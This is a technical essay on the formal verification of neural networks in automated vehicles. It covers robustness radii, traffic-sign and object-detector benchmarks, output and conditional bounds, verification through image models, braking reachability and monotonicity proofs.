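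An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so more can go wrong. The class can change, the box can move, or the object can vanish because its confidence falls below the reporting threshold. Box positions are usually compared by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A full robustness property requires that for every x′ in the ball and every object detected in x, some box reported for x′ has the same class as the original box and an IoU with it of at least a chosen value. Engineers worried about unnecessary braking would also require that no new objects appear.

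### The provable radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each class a score, w·x + b, and picks the class with the highest. Suppose class 1 wins on image x. Its margin over class 2 is

m = (w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂).

If the image changes by δ, the margin becomes m + (w₁ − w₂)·δ. When no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the most harmful change moves every input value by ε in the direction that favours class 2. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, written ‖w₁ − w₂‖₁ and called the 1-norm. Class 1 keeps its lead over class 2 as long as

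ε < m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖₁.

With a margin of 0.6 and a 1-norm of 20, the radius is 0.03. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is 7.65 steps out of 255, so changes of up to 7 steps cannot flip the answer. A change of 8 steps can, unless some values reach the end of the colour scale first. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest result across all the rival classes. The class with the second-highest score may not give the smallest result, because a lower-scoring class may have weights that let it overtake the top class with a smaller input change.

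Under the Euclidean norm, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight difference. If the 20 in the example is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, that length is 0.36 and the radius is 1.66. Turning one colour value from zero to full brightness changes the input by only 1, so it cannot flip the answer.

### What changes in a deep network

A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where no neuron switches between active and inactive. The formula holds in that region with the local slopes, but it can be badly wrong outside it. Suppose a network with one input has a margin of 0.6, which falls by 10 per unit of input change t. The formula gives a radius of 0.06. If a neuron switches on at t = 0.02 and steepens the fall to 40 per unit, the margin reaches zero at t = 0.03, half the predicted distance.

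A verifier therefore needs slopes that are valid throughout the ball. Linear relaxation provides them by guaranteeing that the margin is at least c + a·δ for every permitted δ, where c is a number and a is a list of slopes. The worst δ gives c − ε‖a‖₁, and if this is positive the network is robust. The calculation is the same as for the linear classifier, except that c and a now depend on ε, and a larger ball loosens the relaxation. Researchers search for the largest provable radius by running the verifier repeatedly, raising or lowering ε each time. The result is a lower limit on the true radius, and the nearest known counterexample gives an upper limit.

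### Why researchers prove this property so often

Local robustness means that if a network correctly classifies a labelled image of a pedestrian, changes too small to matter to a person should not alter its answer. This property can be stated without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because the network's answer on the labelled image stands in for the missing functional specification. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an early paper on the subject, explicitly assumes that the image is surrounded by a region that "incontrovertibly supports the decision", so every point in it must have the same class. The user chooses the region. The paper's tool, DLV, searched such regions for misclassifications in networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and the 43 classes of German traffic signs.

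Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn local robustness from data alone, because the property covers images that are not in the data. Writing robustness properties also takes almost no work. Kaulen's 60,000 came from the test images, with one radius for each network, whereas engineers had to think about aircraft encounters to write the ten properties for ACAS Xu.

### Traffic signs

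The clearest automotive test in VNN-COMP uses classifiers that Postovan and Erașcu trained on German traffic signs. The classifiers are binarized networks, in which nearly every weight is +1 or −1. The largest has 1.8 million parameters and takes up 226 kilobytes, compared with 6,932 kilobytes for the same network with 32-bit numbers. The smaller size is an advantage on a small computer in a car. This network correctly classifies 96.5% of the German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones.

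The 45 properties combine three networks, three random test images per network and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). The description gives no unit for the radii, but they are probably steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Verifiers had 480 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifier of 2026 found counterexamples to 36 properties and gave no answer on the other 9. No tool proved any of the 45. The highest number of correct answers in 2023 was also 36, though the images may have been different.

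So at least 80% of these properties are false, even though one of the networks is more than 96% accurate. A counterexample at radius 1 refutes the properties for the same image at every larger radius, so the unanswered properties are probably among those with the smallest radii. Binarization makes proofs difficult because each neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 as its input crosses zero. A verifier that cannot determine the input's sign has to allow for both values, however small the change in the image. Nine images are far too few to estimate how often such networks fail.

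### Object detectors

Verification has been much more successful on the simplified YOLO benchmark, where nearly all properties were proved in an average of at most 300 seconds each. The network returns five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all, and only one box has to keep reporting the original object. A proof therefore shows that the network will not lose the object within the radius, but the box may still be misplaced. Most of the proofs needed branch and bound, since linear relaxation alone proved only 8. The designers had also trained the network against adversarial images, which makes proofs easier.

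*VerifIoU* (2024) deals with the position of the box predicted by a network that locates a runway in an image. Bound propagation gives a limit on how far each edge of the box can move, and these limits must then be converted into a lower limit on IoU. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and no edge moves by more than 2 pixels. The simplest method bounds each operation separately. The overlap is at least 36 × 96 = 3,456 square pixels, and the moved box covers at most 44 × 104 = 4,576. The combined area is then at most 4,000 + 4,576 − 3,456 = 5,120, so the IoU is at least 3,456 / 5,120 = 0.675.

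No box can be both the largest and the smallest, so this limit is too pessimistic. Treating IoU as a single function of the four edges shows that the worst case is the box that shrinks on every side, with an IoU of 3,456/4,000, or 0.864. If the required IoU is 0.7, only the second calculation proves that the requirement is met. *VerifIoU* compares both approaches and finds the second better on its runway network. It leaves full detectors such as YOLO to future work, along with the step that removes overlapping duplicate boxes, which most detectors need. It also leaves open at what distance from the runway detection should be stable and how high the IoU threshold should be. Carmakers would have to answer the same questions for pedestrians themselves, since a verifier can't.

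According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification of detectors does not yet extend to large models and datasets. The paper points to median smoothing as an alternative. This method runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the median position of each box edge. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If someone changes the image by at most ε in the Euclidean norm, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original positions, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε equal to half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The method works for a detector of any size because it does not use the weights. But the percentiles are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it applies to the smoothed detector, not the network itself. The car would also have to run the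 network many times per image.

*COMMIT* (2024) uses smoothing for systems that combine several sensors and return three-dimensional boxes. It splits the range of a disturbance into small intervals, calculates a lower bound on IoU for each, and keeps the lowest bound.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark, CCTSDB, uses a traffic-sign detector with about 100,000 parameters. Verifiers proved 11 of its 39 properties and refuted the other 28. Two rounds earlier, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reported that a tool typically took about 7.7 seconds to find a proof or a counterexample. The properties have only two free inputs, which makes them easier to check. The 2026 organisers were still waiting for a description of the benchmark, so we can conclude little about road safety from these results.

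### Stickers

A sticker on a stop sign changes few pixels but may change them completely, so a ball with a small radius around the original image does not contain the image with the sticker. The input set should instead contain every image that matches the original outside some small square, with any colours inside the square. On a 32 by 32 image, a 5 by 5 sticker has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, and in each position 75 colour values can range over the whole scale. A verifier could treat each position as a separate property, but the wide ranges leave many neurons undecided, so the bounds are likely to be loose.

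None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers stickers. The closest are the VGG-16 properties that let only some pixels change, but the designers picked those pixels at random, so the pixels do not form a patch.

### What training for provability costs

Networks trained in the ordinary way are often not robust at all, and their bounds are usually too loose for a proof. Kaulen used MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of two errors: the error on the worst changed image that a quick search can find, and the largest error that interval arithmetic cannot rule out. Reducing the second error pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

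The table gives Ladner and colleagues' full results for Kaulen's six networks, each tested on 10,000 images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the proved share, which gives an upper limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly.

| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
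| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

Good networks with ordinary training classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained for provable robustness are more than 10 percentage points less accurate when the radius is 2 steps and more than 35 points less accurate when it is 8 steps, although part of the gap may be due to their small size.

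At the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved it robust on a smaller share of images. The wide network may still be more robust, since the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. An engineer has to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

This trade is hard to accept for a pedestrian detector, because the detector would certainly miss more pedestrians in ordinary daylight in exchange for protection against pixel changes that may never occur on a road.

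### What a proved ball leaves out

Local robustness means only that the answer does not change, so a wrong answer can be robust too. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust around every image, at any radius. The proved shares in the table therefore count only images that the network also classifies correctly. Images on the road have no labels, so checking robustness for each new image would not show whether the answer was right.

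Small balls also contain few real disturbances. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a light wall and camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, values along the edge of the coat may change by more than 100 steps, which puts the next frame far outside a ball of radius 8. Brightening a light grey surface of value 200 by 5% changes it by 10 steps, which is also outside the ball. Fog and low sun change images much more, and proofs about them need differently shaped input sets.

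Sensor noise alone can push an image outside the ball. Suppose that each colour value varies independently around its true value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 steps. A value then strays by more than 8 steps, which takes the image outside the ball, about six times in 100,000. A 32 by 32 colour image stays inside 82% of the time, but a one-megapixel image has about 190 stray values on average and almost never stays inside. Such a small number of stray values would seldom change the network's answer, but the proof does not cover the image.

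The guarantee holds only within balls around the chosen images, and these fill a tiny fraction of the pixel space. For a 32 by 32 colour image and a radius of 8/255, the ball covers at most 16/255 of the range of each of 3,072 values, so it fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space. Balls around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of it.

Volume is a poor measure of coverage, so these figures are less damning than they sound. Nearly all of the pixel space is coloured static that no camera produces, so a proof about it would be worthless, and the set of all possible photographs probably has negligible volume too. Doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, yet the images in it still show much the same scene. A better measure is the chance that the next image from the car's camera falls inside a proved ball. For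 balls of this kind, that chance is probably close to zero because of the one-pixel shifts.

A larger radius is not always better, because a network can also be too insensitive. On an unlit road at night, a pedestrian's clothes may differ from the background by no more than 8 steps. The image with the pedestrian then lies inside the ball of radius 8 around the image of the empty road. If a verifier proves that the network answers "no pedestrian" throughout that ball, it has proved that the network misses this person. A human driver might miss them too, but a good camera records the difference, and a network could use it. The assumption that all images in the ball have the same class is false here.

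*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that real classifiers of handwritten digits can be provably robust to small changes that make people see a different digit. Training a classifier to resist small changes made it worse at detecting changes that altered the digit.

### Replies to the objections

The coverage objection is weaker if the proofs are treated as a sample. The first network in the table is provably robust on 66.0% of 10,000 test images. If new images come from the same source, the share for them should be within about one percentage point of that. This estimate applies to all such images, without any single ball having to contain them. The estimate fails if the road differs from the test set, as Belgian signs differ from German ones, and 66% is far too low for a safety function.

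Counterexamples are useful even if the proofs cover little. One altered image is enough to show that a traffic-sign classifier is not robust, and the 36 found in 2026 revealed failures that an accuracy figure of 96.5% did not show. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests using such images for further training or showing them to a human tester, and Grese and Pasareanu also recommend retraining on them.

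Ordinary local robustness covers only small regions around single points, and Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to enlarge them. A clustering algorithm groups the data until each group contains a single label. A verifier then finds the largest radius around each group's centre within which the network always gives the same answer. The car could store these regions and check at run time whether the current reading falls into one. For a driver-reaction predictor with a modest number of measured inputs, the method might cover a useful share of ordinary driving. It is less promising for images, where the centre of a group is a blurred average of many photographs.

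Engineers can also base the disturbances on expert knowledge. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. They asked domain experts what could disturb the measurements, and replaced the plain ball with random noise, a slow drift, missing data and a change of amplitude. The two networks each have one hidden layer of ten neurons, so the verifier Marabou always returns a proof or a counterexample. The proofs cover only the networks, not the steps that turn raw measurements into network inputs, which were not designed for verification. This approach would suit a car's battery or braking estimator well, because it has only a few physical inputs. For a camera, the equivalent is to vary the brightness or the fog instead of individual pixels.

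## Output bounds: the answer stays within limits

Local robustness compares a network's answers with one another. An output bound compares them with a limit that engineers set beforehand, so a proof can rule out an answer that is dangerous in itself. An unconditional bound applies to every input the network can receive:

a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x.

"The steering angle never exceeds 5 degrees in either direction" has this form. A conditional bound applies only to inputs that meet a condition C:

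if C(x), then f(x) ≤ b.

For example, if the road bends sharply to the right, the network must not suggest steering left.

### Limits that hold for every input

A car does not need a proof about its network to keep a steering command between two limits. A function after the network can do it:

clip(y) = min(max(y, a), b)

Engineers can specify, inspect and test the line of code that limits the output like other conventional code, and it keeps working after they retrain the network. Some networks already contain an equivalent step. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a braking controller whose last step forces the command into the range from 0 to 1. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers that end in a sigmoid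 function, which always keeps the output between 0 and 1, or a tanh function, which always keeps it between −1 and 1.

A proof is still worth the effort in a few cases. A clip limits the size of an error but not its direction, so if the network outputs 40 degrees to the left in a right-hand bend, a clip at 5 degrees still steers the car left. If a verifier has proved that the raw output stays within the limits, the clip should never act, and if it does, engineers know to look for a fault elsewhere, such as corrupted memory. Limits inside the network can matter too, because a processor that stores each value in a fixed number of bits can overflow in a middle layer, and a clip after the last layer can't prevent that.

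Computing a network's exact output range can take a long time. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes Sherlock, a tool that combines mixed-integer programming with a local search for more extreme outputs. On networks with thousands of neurons, it outperformed mixed-integer programming alone, but one case took more than three days.

### A highway motion predictor

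Conditional bounds are easiest to write when the condition is one of the network's inputs. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) verified a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway. Its 84 measured inputs describe the car's recent speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration, built from several bell curves. The property is that if there is a vehicle on the left, the mean leftward speed stays below a threshold.

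The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of this dangerous manoeuvre. They then translated each network into mixed-integer constraints, using a method that *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) introduced for measuring how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. Running on a 12-core cloud machine, the solver searched for the highest leftward speed the network could suggest with a vehicle on the left.

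| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Highest leftward speed | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found; proved never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum speed but could prove a limit of 3 m/s. This kind of solver keeps track of the highest speed it has found so far and a ceiling that the speed cannot exceed for any input. It has found the maximum only when the two meet, but it can prove the limit once the ceiling falls to 3 m/s.

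A limit of 3 m/s would give little protection, because at that speed a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. At 0.47 m/s it takes more than 7 seconds. The more useful finding is that some networks trained on the same data did not satisfy the safety property. This surprised Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, because the data contained no dangerous examples. Checking the data was therefore not enough, and the solver identified the networks that had not learned the rule.

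The bound also covers only the mean. If this is the mean of the whole distribution, a network could give a 50% probability to staying in lane and 50% to moving left at 2 m/s, and the mean would be only 1 m/s. If it is the centre of each bell curve, the tails can still extend beyond the bound.

Since the position of the vehicle on the left is an input, engineers could also clip the leftward speed whenever that vehicle is present. This would protect the car whatever the network had learned, but like the proof, it depends on the sensors detecting the vehicle.

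In more recent work, the limit varies with the situation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) verifies adaptive cruise control networks with two or four layers of 64 neurons, which receive the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The proof covers unlimited driving time instead of a single output. For one retrained network, the proof of safety holds everywhere except in a region of distances and speeds, which an emergency braking controller could cover.

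### Conditions with no definition in pixels

A camera network's input is an image, not a statement such as "the road bends right", so the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki described for pedestrians affects every conditional bound on images. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same problem for the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears.

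*Vehicle* (2024) calls the general problem the embedding gap. Engineers write specifications about meaningful quantities, but the network receives a list of numbers, so a proof needs a function that converts the quantities into those numbers. For the motion predictor, this function only has to order 84 measurements and perhaps rescale them. For a network that takes camera images, it would have to turn a road, a car's position and the weather into an image, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that nobody knows how to do this mathematically.

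Dropping the condition does not help, because a useful network has to steer left in left-hand bends. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that widening the input set to all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

### Recognising the condition inside the network

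Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked with a network from Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network is a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings separately. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Their method has four steps.

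1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right. Engineers then train a small classifier h to reproduce the labels. Its input is the list of neuron values n in one of the network's last layers, not the image.
2. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer. These ranges define a set S.
3. A verifier looks for values n in S for which h answers "bends right" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output. If there are none, the property holds for every image whose values fall in S, assuming that h is always correct.
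4. In the car, a monitor checks whether each new image gives values inside S, and raises a warning if one does not.

The verifier doesn't have to analyse the early layers, which do most of the image processing and may contain millions of neurons, because the monitor checks the list of values n that they produce for each image. Engineers could instead calculate S from the network's weights, which would make the monitor unnecessary, but the calculated ranges are so wide that they include values no real road image would produce.

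Recording each neuron's range separately can also leave S too large. Suppose the layer has two neurons, both with recorded values from 0 to 1, and the remaining layers steer 20(n₁ − n₂) degrees to the left. Suppose also that h outputs "bends right" when n₂ is at least 0.6. The verifier must then allow n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0.6, which steers 8 degrees to the left. If n₁ − n₂ never exceeded 0.1 in the data, adding that constraint to S lowers the maximum to 2 degrees. For this reason, Cheng, Huang and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

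The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. Using this data, the researchers proved that the network does not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. The unproved property matters more in practice, since a car that drives straight on in a bend also leaves its lane.

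The classifier could not recognise some conditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, where it did little better than chance. This is probably because the last layers keep only the information that the output needs, and this network had apparently discarded information about the other vehicles. The motion predictor received this condition directly as an input, but it was unavailable here. The failure is still informative, because a network that discards this information cannot take neighbouring vehicles into account.

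### When the classifier is wrong

Step 3 assumes that h is right about every possible image, which nobody can check. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore also work out what remains if it makes mistakes. They divide all images by probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h answers "yes" | α | β |
| h answers "no" | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The β images don't weaken the guarantee, because they only make the proof cover more images than it has to. The γ images are right-hand bends that the proof leaves out, so the claim is correct with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on all the images used to train h.

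This figure can look much better than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not of right-hand bends. Suppose that 2% of images show a right-hand bend and h misses one in ten of them. Then γ is 0.002 and the guarantee is 99.8%, but 10% of the bends have no proof. With a classifier that always answered "no", the verifier would find no violation, since no values meet the condition, and the guarantee would still be 98%. The share of bends that the proof misses, γ/(α + γ), is less misleading. It is 10% for the first classifier and 100% for the second.

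The monitor checks only whether the neuron values are in range, so it doesn't catch these errors. The classifier depends on the same early layers as the steering output. If those layers encode a shadow as the edge of the road, both outputs may be wrong on the same image, and the proof may then leave out an image on which the steering is wrong.

Each warning from the monitor gives engineers a reason to widen S, which invalidates the old proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse most of it. The old proof contains a set of permitted values for every layer, so engineers only need to show that the new inputs still produce values inside one of the old sets. In the paper's example, a neuron's old range was 0 to 12. After the inputs are widened slightly, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.4, but an exact solver finds a true maximum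 of 6.2, so the rest of the proof still holds. If engineers retrain the network slightly, they can check the layers in parallel. On a one-tenth scale car that followed a lane by camera, the new proof took as little as 0.16% of the original time.

### A separate network as the specification

Xie and colleagues avoid the shared layers by training a second network g that recognises the condition directly from the image. The property is then that if g(x) = "stop sign", f(x) = "decelerate". They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish such networks for everyone to use.

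The disadvantage is that the verifier has to process both networks from the pixels onwards. Xie and colleagues reduced German traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and used classifiers with three layers of 12 neurons and specification networks with three layers of 5. They tested whether the classifier outputs the same class whenever the specification network recognises a sign, for ten types of sign and five trained versions of each network. The verifier proved all the properties. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, which timed out.

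Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the success with traffic signs. Another possibility is that some specification networks almost never output "yes", which would make the property easy to prove for the same reason as with the classifier that always outputs "no". The paper does not report how accurate these networks were.

A specification network can also exclude unrealistic images from verification. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and required the property to hold only for images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. This condition changed the counterexamples for digits from mostly random noise to images that looked like digits.

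### Proofs through a learned image model

Another approach generates the images instead of recognising the condition. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a variational autoencoder on 80-by-64-pixel greyscale camera images from a driving simulator. Its encoder compresses each image to 8 numbers, z, and its decoder D turns them back into an image. Placing the decoder in front of the steering network F gives a combined network, F(D(z)), with 8 inputs instead of 5,120.

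The input sets are regions in this space of 8 numbers. To build them, the researchers grouped the images by steering value, with negative values for left, encoded each group, and drew a boundary around the points within two standard deviations of the group's mean. They used α,β-CROWN to verify five properties for two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. They also retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added blur and repeated the proofs.

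| Steering value of the images | Required output | Not proved on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | At most 0 | None |
| Positive | At least 0 | ResNet18, brightness 50–150% |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 | None |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | NvidiaNet, brightness 80–120% and 60–140%, and blur of 3–4 pixels; ResNet18, brightness 50–150% |

Both networks satisfied all five properties on unaltered images, and each proof took less than a second. On altered images, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. Verifying the first two properties directly on the pixels took about ten times as long.

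These properties are weaker than they look because they describe images by a steering value, not by the road. The paper defines this value in two ways. In the text, it is the angle that the simulator's autopilot chose, so the property means that the network agrees with the autopilot to within a range. In the formula that defines the groups, it is the output of the network under test. Under the second definition, the property is nearly circular, because it requires the network to steer to the right on images similar to those on which it already does so.

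The proof also covers only images that the decoder can produce from codes inside the boundary. The two-standard-deviation rule leaves out the most unusual images, although the researchers enlarge the regions slightly to compensate. To extend a limit to real images, engineers would need a number e such that |F(x) − F(D(z))| ≤ e for every real image x and its code z. A proved limit of b would then become b + e. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that such a number exists and aim for about 1% of the output, but they can measure it only on the images they have.

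### From a braking command to a stopped car

Proving that a car stops in time takes more than a limit on one output, because the verifier has to follow the car over many steps, with a new image at each one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* does this for emergency braking. A generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, produces the image the camera would see at a given distance from an obstacle. The verifier then combines the generator, the controller and the car's motion over several steps into one large network.

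This generator also receives random numbers, whose range has no physical meaning, to vary its images. Geng and colleagues removed them, so each combination of distance and speed produces exactly one image. On their four test systems, this made the calculated limits between 1.9 and 69 times narrower and the generated images closer to real ones. But a single image per situation leaves out changes in light and weather. The average error in the braking command was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.123 for the adversarial network. An average cannot serve as e in the calculation above, because individual errors may be much larger.

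Akinwande and colleagues kept the variation but tied it to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and asked whether the car always stops short of the obstacle in each cell.

| Image model | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe case found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale adversarial network | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
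| Greyscale adversarial network | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with physical quantities | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

About a third of the cells contain a start that ends in failure, though some of these may be starts from which even full braking could not stop the car. The greyscale result took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The colour result is unfinished, with 1,822 cells still to analyse after 550 hours. The colour analysis also uses a simpler distance estimator than the original benchmark, because the original estimator takes much longer to verify. The simpler one is off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original.

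The only complete result is for the less faithful image model, an adversarial network that generates greyscale images. Its images score 0.449 against the simulator's on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the new colour model's images score 0.823. The colour model still imitates a simulator rather than a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

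## Monotonicity and other rules on how the output must change

Engineers can't always give a number for an output bound. They may disagree about how hard a car should brake at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 50 metres ahead, yet agree that it should brake at least as hard at 25 metres per second and the same distance. This rule is a hyperproperty because it compares the network's outputs for two inputs. It can hold for every speed and distance the car may meet, not only those near measured values.

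### A braking demand that never falls with speed

Take a tiny network that computes a braking demand from speed v and distance d, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

b(v, d) = ReLU(v − d) + 0.5·ReLU(v − 2d)

The two-copy encoding can prove that b is monotone in v, meaning that b never falls when v rises and d stays fixed. The verifier searches for a speed v′ above v at which b(v′, d) < b(v, d). The two copies share d, so the combined network has three inputs. Each copy has two neurons, so an exact solver has to consider up to 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Ties aside, only six can occur, because the second neuron is active only when the first is, and a neuron that is active at v is also active at v′. If all four neurons are active, the demand rises by 1.5(v′ − v). In the other five cases it rises or stays the same, so the property holds.

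Interval arithmetic fails on this encoding because it places each copy's output between 0 and 1.5, which allows the difference to be anything from −1.5 to 1.5.

The other method needs only one copy of the network and bounds the sign of the gradient. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) requires that the derivative with respect to a monotone input never be negative. A ReLU neuron has slope 0 or 1, so the slope of b in v is s₁ + 0.5·s₂, where s₁ and s₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible slope is therefore 0, which proves monotonicity without splitting into cases.

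If the network also contains the term −0.25·ReLU(v − 0.5), which training could easily produce, the slope becomes s₁ + 0.5·s₂ − 0.25·s₃. Its lower limit is −0.25, so the bound no longer settles whether the demand can fall as v rises. Splitting into cases by which neurons are active does settle it. When v is above 0.5 but below d, only the third neuron is active and the slope is exactly −0.25. At d = 1, the demand falls from 0 to −0.125 as v goes from 0.5 to 1, which is a counterexample.

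If the car sets negative demands to zero, this particular violation disappears, because it occurs only where the demand is negative. Engineers should therefore include the cut-off in the network they verify. The cut-off would not help if the network also added a constant 0.2, because the demand would then fall from 0.2 to 0.075.

### What the proof costs, and what a failed proof is worth

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) showed that deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. A pair of inputs can show that a network is not monotone, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that a network is monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short argument for the hardness. It starts from a network g(z) that outputs zero everywhere exactly when a given logical formula has no solution, and builds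 ReLU(g(z) − t) for t between 0 and 1. Wherever g is positive, the output falls as t rises. A fast method for deciding whether the new network's output ever falls as t rises would therefore also quickly decide whether the formula has a solution.

So in the worst case monotonicity is as hard to verify as local robustness, and the same solvers can handle it. Networks with sigmoid activations are harder still. Wurm thinks this explains why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

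Published monotonicity proofs for networks in road vehicles are hard to find, and the nearest work is on aircraft. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that Airbus's validated engineering models need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so a small network has to replace them. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* uses mixed-integer programming to check whether such a braking-distance network is monotonic. If it isn't, the method calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails.

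Such limits can be calculated for the altered braking network. If the input square is divided into 16 cells with sides of 0.25, one cell lies entirely in the region where the slope is negative and two more lie partly in it, so the rule fails on at least 6.25% and at most 18.75% of the square. The true figure is 12.5%, and smaller cells would narrow the range. This is more useful than a single counterexample because engineers can see where to retrain the network or hand over to a simpler controller. These percentages are shares of the input square, not of driving time, and a car may spend most of a motorway journey in the affected region.

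### Networks that are monotone by construction

Engineers can also choose an architecture that guarantees the rule holds. If no weight is negative and every activation function is non-decreasing, raising an input cannot lower any neuron's value in any layer. Engineers reverse the sign of any input that should lower the output. The original b is such a network if its inputs are v and −d. Its hidden weights are then 1, 1, 1 and 2, and its output weights are 1 and 0.5. A reviewer or a short script can confirm monotonicity by reading these six numbers, which restores a little of the inspection that an opaque network otherwise rules out. The altered network fails this check because one of its output weights is −0.25.

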